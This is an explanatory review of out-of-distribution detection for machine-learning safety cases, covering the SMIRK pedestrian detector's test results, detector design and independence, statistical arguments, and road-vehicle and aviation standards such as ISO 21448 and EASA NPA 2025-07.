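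The results for each type of pedestrian explain most of the difference. Of the 2,762 added misses, 203 were of the child, 13 were of the businesswoman and 2,546 were of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. The development data contained no construction workers, so the detector rejected input unlike the training data, roughly as its designers intended. The harm comes from responding to an unfamiliar person in the same way as to an unfamiliar object. The team's log of erroneous behaviour covers hidden pedestrians, distant children and objects at close range, but not the construction worker.

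The last row of the table has another problem because the test report applies a looser limit than the written requirement. The requirement allows 1% of five-frame sequences to have more than one miss, while the report allows 3%. The network alone meets both limits, but with the detector 2.3% of sequences fail, which meets only the looser one. An assessor would have to find out which limit the hazard analysis supports before accepting the claim.

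The team also tested the complete system in 25 simulated drives with a pedestrian. They selected the drives from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first possible frame in every drive and avoided 23 collisions, but this was too late to prevent the other two. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. The construction worker appeared in only four of the drives, too few to reveal a fault that affected about 4% of his images.

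SMIRK never braked in 13 drives with shapes, but spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids are the only OOD objects in any of these tests. Even if the 80 scenarios that generated the test images counted as independent random samples, a perfect result would support a miss rate below about 4% for those shapes. It would not establish any limit on the miss rate for other objects, such as deer.

### What the developers say the case does not show

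Borg and colleagues acknowledge many limits. The simulator contains only scripted objects, so its non-pedestrian examples vary very little. All the shapes share one simple radar signature, and a more realistic one might have changed the results. The team did not systematically analyse how the argument would carry over to a real vehicle, but expects the data and deployment stages to change most. The safety case also leaves out deliberate attacks and the effect of other driver assistance systems in the same car.

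The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest they were liable, so the team removed most traces of which partner had contributed what from the evidence. The developers accept that this weakens the study's validity. The missing information would matter even more for a real product, because an assessor needs to know who ran each test and whether they were independent.

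The SMIRK team still claims sufficient evidence that the system's machine learning is safe within its operational design domain (ODD). The results for the construction worker make that claim look generous. Readers can question it because the team reported the misses in enough detail to show a pattern that the total alone would have hidden.

### Uses before deployment

The same detector can also be useful before a system enters service. Hodge and colleagues' October 2025 review describes several such uses, starting with checking the training data. Engineers can fit a detector to the training images and then give it images of every condition and object in the specification. Low scores show where the training data may have gaps. For SMIRK, low scores for construction workers could have prompted the team to add workers to the training data, instead of cancelling braking for them later.

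The right correction depends on the cause. If an image lies outside the ODD, it probably does not belong in the training set. If it lies inside the ODD but scores low, the developers may need more images like it. If the data cover it well and the network still gets it wrong, they may need to change the model or its training. If they can't fill a gap in the data, they can narrow the ODD to exclude it.

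Incorrect labels make this search less reliable. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 OOD detection methods whose classifiers were trained on unreliable labels. Detection became clearly worse overall, and many methods could not separate misclassified ID images from OOD images. A low score may therefore indicate a labelling mistake rather than missing data, and people have to look at the images to tell which.

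Detector requirements also belong at the start of the project. Besides asking for numerical targets, the review says that engineers should work out the need for detection from what the system will do after a flag. Suppose the risk budget allows 100 failures per million inputs from accepted OOD images. If 10,000 of those inputs are OOD and the network is wrong on half of them, the miss rate m must satisfy

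10,000 × m × 0.5 ≤ 100

so m can be at most 2%. A target that comes from a leaderboard has no such connection to the risk.

Engineers can use the detector in acceptance testing before release. Hodge and colleagues suggest measuring how often it flags inputs and how accurate the flags are. If trial drives inside the ODD produce many correct flags, the training data do not cover the ODD well enough and the system is not ready. The acceptance test should apply every limit to the network and detector together, because for SMIRK, a test of false detections alone would have misleadingly indicated great success.

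The review also warns that a high score on any measure does not guarantee safety. Even 99% accuracy may not be enough, since a system that makes ten critical decisions an hour would fail about once every ten hours.

### Detectors inside the model and around it

Hodge and colleagues divide detectors into filters and wrappers. A filter, which they write as M_OOD ⊂ M, is part of the model M and uses the model's features or outputs. A wrapper, which they write as M_OOD(M), is a second algorithm placed around the model. A filter is efficient because the system runs only one algorithm, but its performance depends closely on the model's. A wrapper can assess inputs independently of the model, though developers often have to fit it to one model.

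A safety argument usually needs the detector to work when the network fails, but a detector that uses the network's features may fail at the same time. For example, Li and colleagues trained a network without images of dogs, and it gave dogs much the same features as cats. This single fault caused both the network's wrong answer and the detector's failure to warn of it.

The safety argument can be much weaker if the detector and the network fail on the same inputs. Suppose that, in a test on OOD inputs, the network is wrong on 10% of the inputs and the detector accepts 10% of the inputs. If the two failures are independent, the system accepts a wrong answer on 1% of the inputs. If the detector fails exactly where the network does, the system accepts a wrong answer on 10%. The safety case therefore needs the detector's miss rate on the OOD inputs that the network gets wrong, because the overall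 miss rate is 10% in both situations.

Calling a detector a wrapper does not make it independent. The review classes the Mahalanobis score as a wrapper, although it uses features from the network it monitors. It is more informative to list what the detector and the network share:

| Detector | Shared with the network |
|---|---|
| Softmax or energy score | All layers, training images, camera |
| Mahalanobis or histogram score | Layers up to the one it reads, training images, camera |
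| SMIRK's autoencoder | Training images, camera, and the box that the network draws |
| Nearest-neighbour score with a separate encoder | ID images and camera |
| Position check for a landing aircraft | None of these, if other sensors supply the position |

SMIRK's autoencoder works on pixels and has its own layers, so it avoids the most direct form of shared failure with the pedestrian-detection network. However, it runs only after that network has detected a pedestrian, so it can't raise a warning when the network misses one. This is acceptable for preventing ghost braking, but the autoencoder provides no evidence against the other hazard, failing to brake for a real pedestrian.

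### Why benchmark results do not establish safety claims

Cheng and colleagues argue that a checker such as an OOD detector must be engineered even more rigorously than the component it checks, yet many detectors are themselves built with machine learning. They also object that OOD data are usually defined as data that "differ significantly" from the training data, which is too vague to determine which measure of performance matters for safety.

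Their example is expected calibration error, which measures how closely a network's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A network that is right on 60% of the predictions it makes with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated at that level but still wrong on 40% of them. Improving this measure can take a lot of work without supporting any claim about the error rate. The same objection applies to AUROC, which averages over thresholds the system will never use.

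They propose starting from four safety requirements:

1. The detector accepts only inputs inside the operational domain that people have specified.
2. If the network reports that it is uncertain, its output counts as correct.
3. If the network is certain, its error rate stays below a set limit.
4. If the network is uncertain, the detector labels the input OOD.

Requirements 1 and 4 apply to the detector. It must accept only inputs that are in the specified domain (requirement 1) and on which the network is certain (requirement 4). Engineers can test the two requirements separately, and the detector does not have to estimate uncertainty. For SMIRK, checking the contents of one box would be weak evidence for requirement 1, because the box leaves out most of the road and sky.

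A detector that rejects everything meets both requirements, so a usable system also needs a limit on false alarms. The error limit in requirement 3 may also not hold for the inputs that the detector accepts. Suppose the network is certain about 10,000 inputs and wrong on 10 of them, an error rate of 0.1%. If the detector accepts 1,000 of these inputs, including all 10 errors, the error rate among accepted inputs is 1%. Cheng and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by showing directly that the network's error rate on accepted inputs is below the limit.

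Such claims are difficult to prove formally, so engineers use hypothesis testing, as in a medical trial. They start by assuming that the error rate among accepted inputs is too high, and reject this assumption only if the test results would be very unlikely if it were true. By the same calculation as for miss rates, about 3,000 independent accepted inputs without an error would support the claim that the error rate is below 0.1%.

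The assessor then combines the confidence in each piece of evidence into confidence in the whole argument. Cheng and colleagues recommend Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets the assessor divide belief between "true", "false" and "unknown". The conclusion can have noticeably less support than any of the claims behind it. In a simple case with independent evidence, four necessary claims with 95% support each give the conclusion about 81% support (0.95⁴).

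Cheng and colleagues acknowledge three open problems. First, engineers need a suitable population to sample, which the year of fleet recordings mentioned earlier is meant to provide. Second, they need an objective way to decide when a network is certain, because its stated confidence may be far too high. Cheng and colleagues suggest checking both whether the original prediction was right and what the network predicts after small random changes to the input. Third, people must specify the operational domain in terms that a detector could recognise. If the domain is "Munich", a detector is unlikely to tell whether an image comes from Munich or another German city. Weather and the appearance of pedestrians are more suitable terms, while a satellite position would identify the city.

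### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, deals with malfunctions. It rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it, then assigns a level from A to D. Henriksson reports that the standard's part on software lists 75 techniques for reducing risk. For level D, the most demanding, about two-thirds either do not apply to machine learning or would need adapting. One of these techniques is fault injection, in which engineers corrupt a value to test how the software handles the error, but corrupting one weight in a network with millions reveals very little.

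ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed, for example because they perceive their surroundings poorly. It calls for developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and an OOD detector can help with the unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

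Borg and colleagues note that under standards such as ISO 21448, each organisation decides how to collect its evidence and argue that the evidence is sufficient. Henriksson, writing before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, expected it and ISO 21448 to leave the same gap, because they did not explain how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. He proposes plotting risk (the error rate among accepted inputs) against coverage (the share of inputs accepted) as the detector's threshold changes. A safety engineer can then read off how much availability the system would lose under a given error limit.

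### Rules and guidance in aviation

EASA's machine learning guidance introduces "learning assurance", its term for showing that developers controlled the data and training process well enough. *CoDANN II*, a joint research report by EASA and Daedalean, covers OOD detection in the safety assessment and in the analysis of a system that detects other aircraft. These documents are advice for applicants and are not law.

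EASA has also begun to write formal rules. It published the proposal NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as "a new set of detailed specifications on artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthiness". The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and includes acceptable means of compliance, which are methods that EASA recognises but does not require. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that public consultation was to last three months. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) adds that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

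Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has consulted on a special condition, a set of extra requirements for designs that existing rules do not cover. Its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* refers to an earlier EASA paper as "a first set of usable guidance". The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have also been preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation products that contain machine learning.

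| Document | Latest dated step | Does it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Yes, but it reaches most certified aircraft systems through aviation rules |
| EASA's machine learning guidance | Published | No |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Consultation opened in November 2025 | No, it is a proposal |
| UK special condition | Put out for consultation | Only on a project to which the authority applies it |
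| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 | In preparation in 2025 | Only through a contract or a regulator's decision |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Only through a contract or a law that refers to it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Only through a contract or a law that refers to it |

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its machine learning component. Defining the component's operational design domain and tracing it back to the conditions in which the aircraft will fly remain particularly difficult. If the system is specified for "clear daylight", for example, the developers have to decide which range of image brightness the monitor should accept and justify that range to the regulator.
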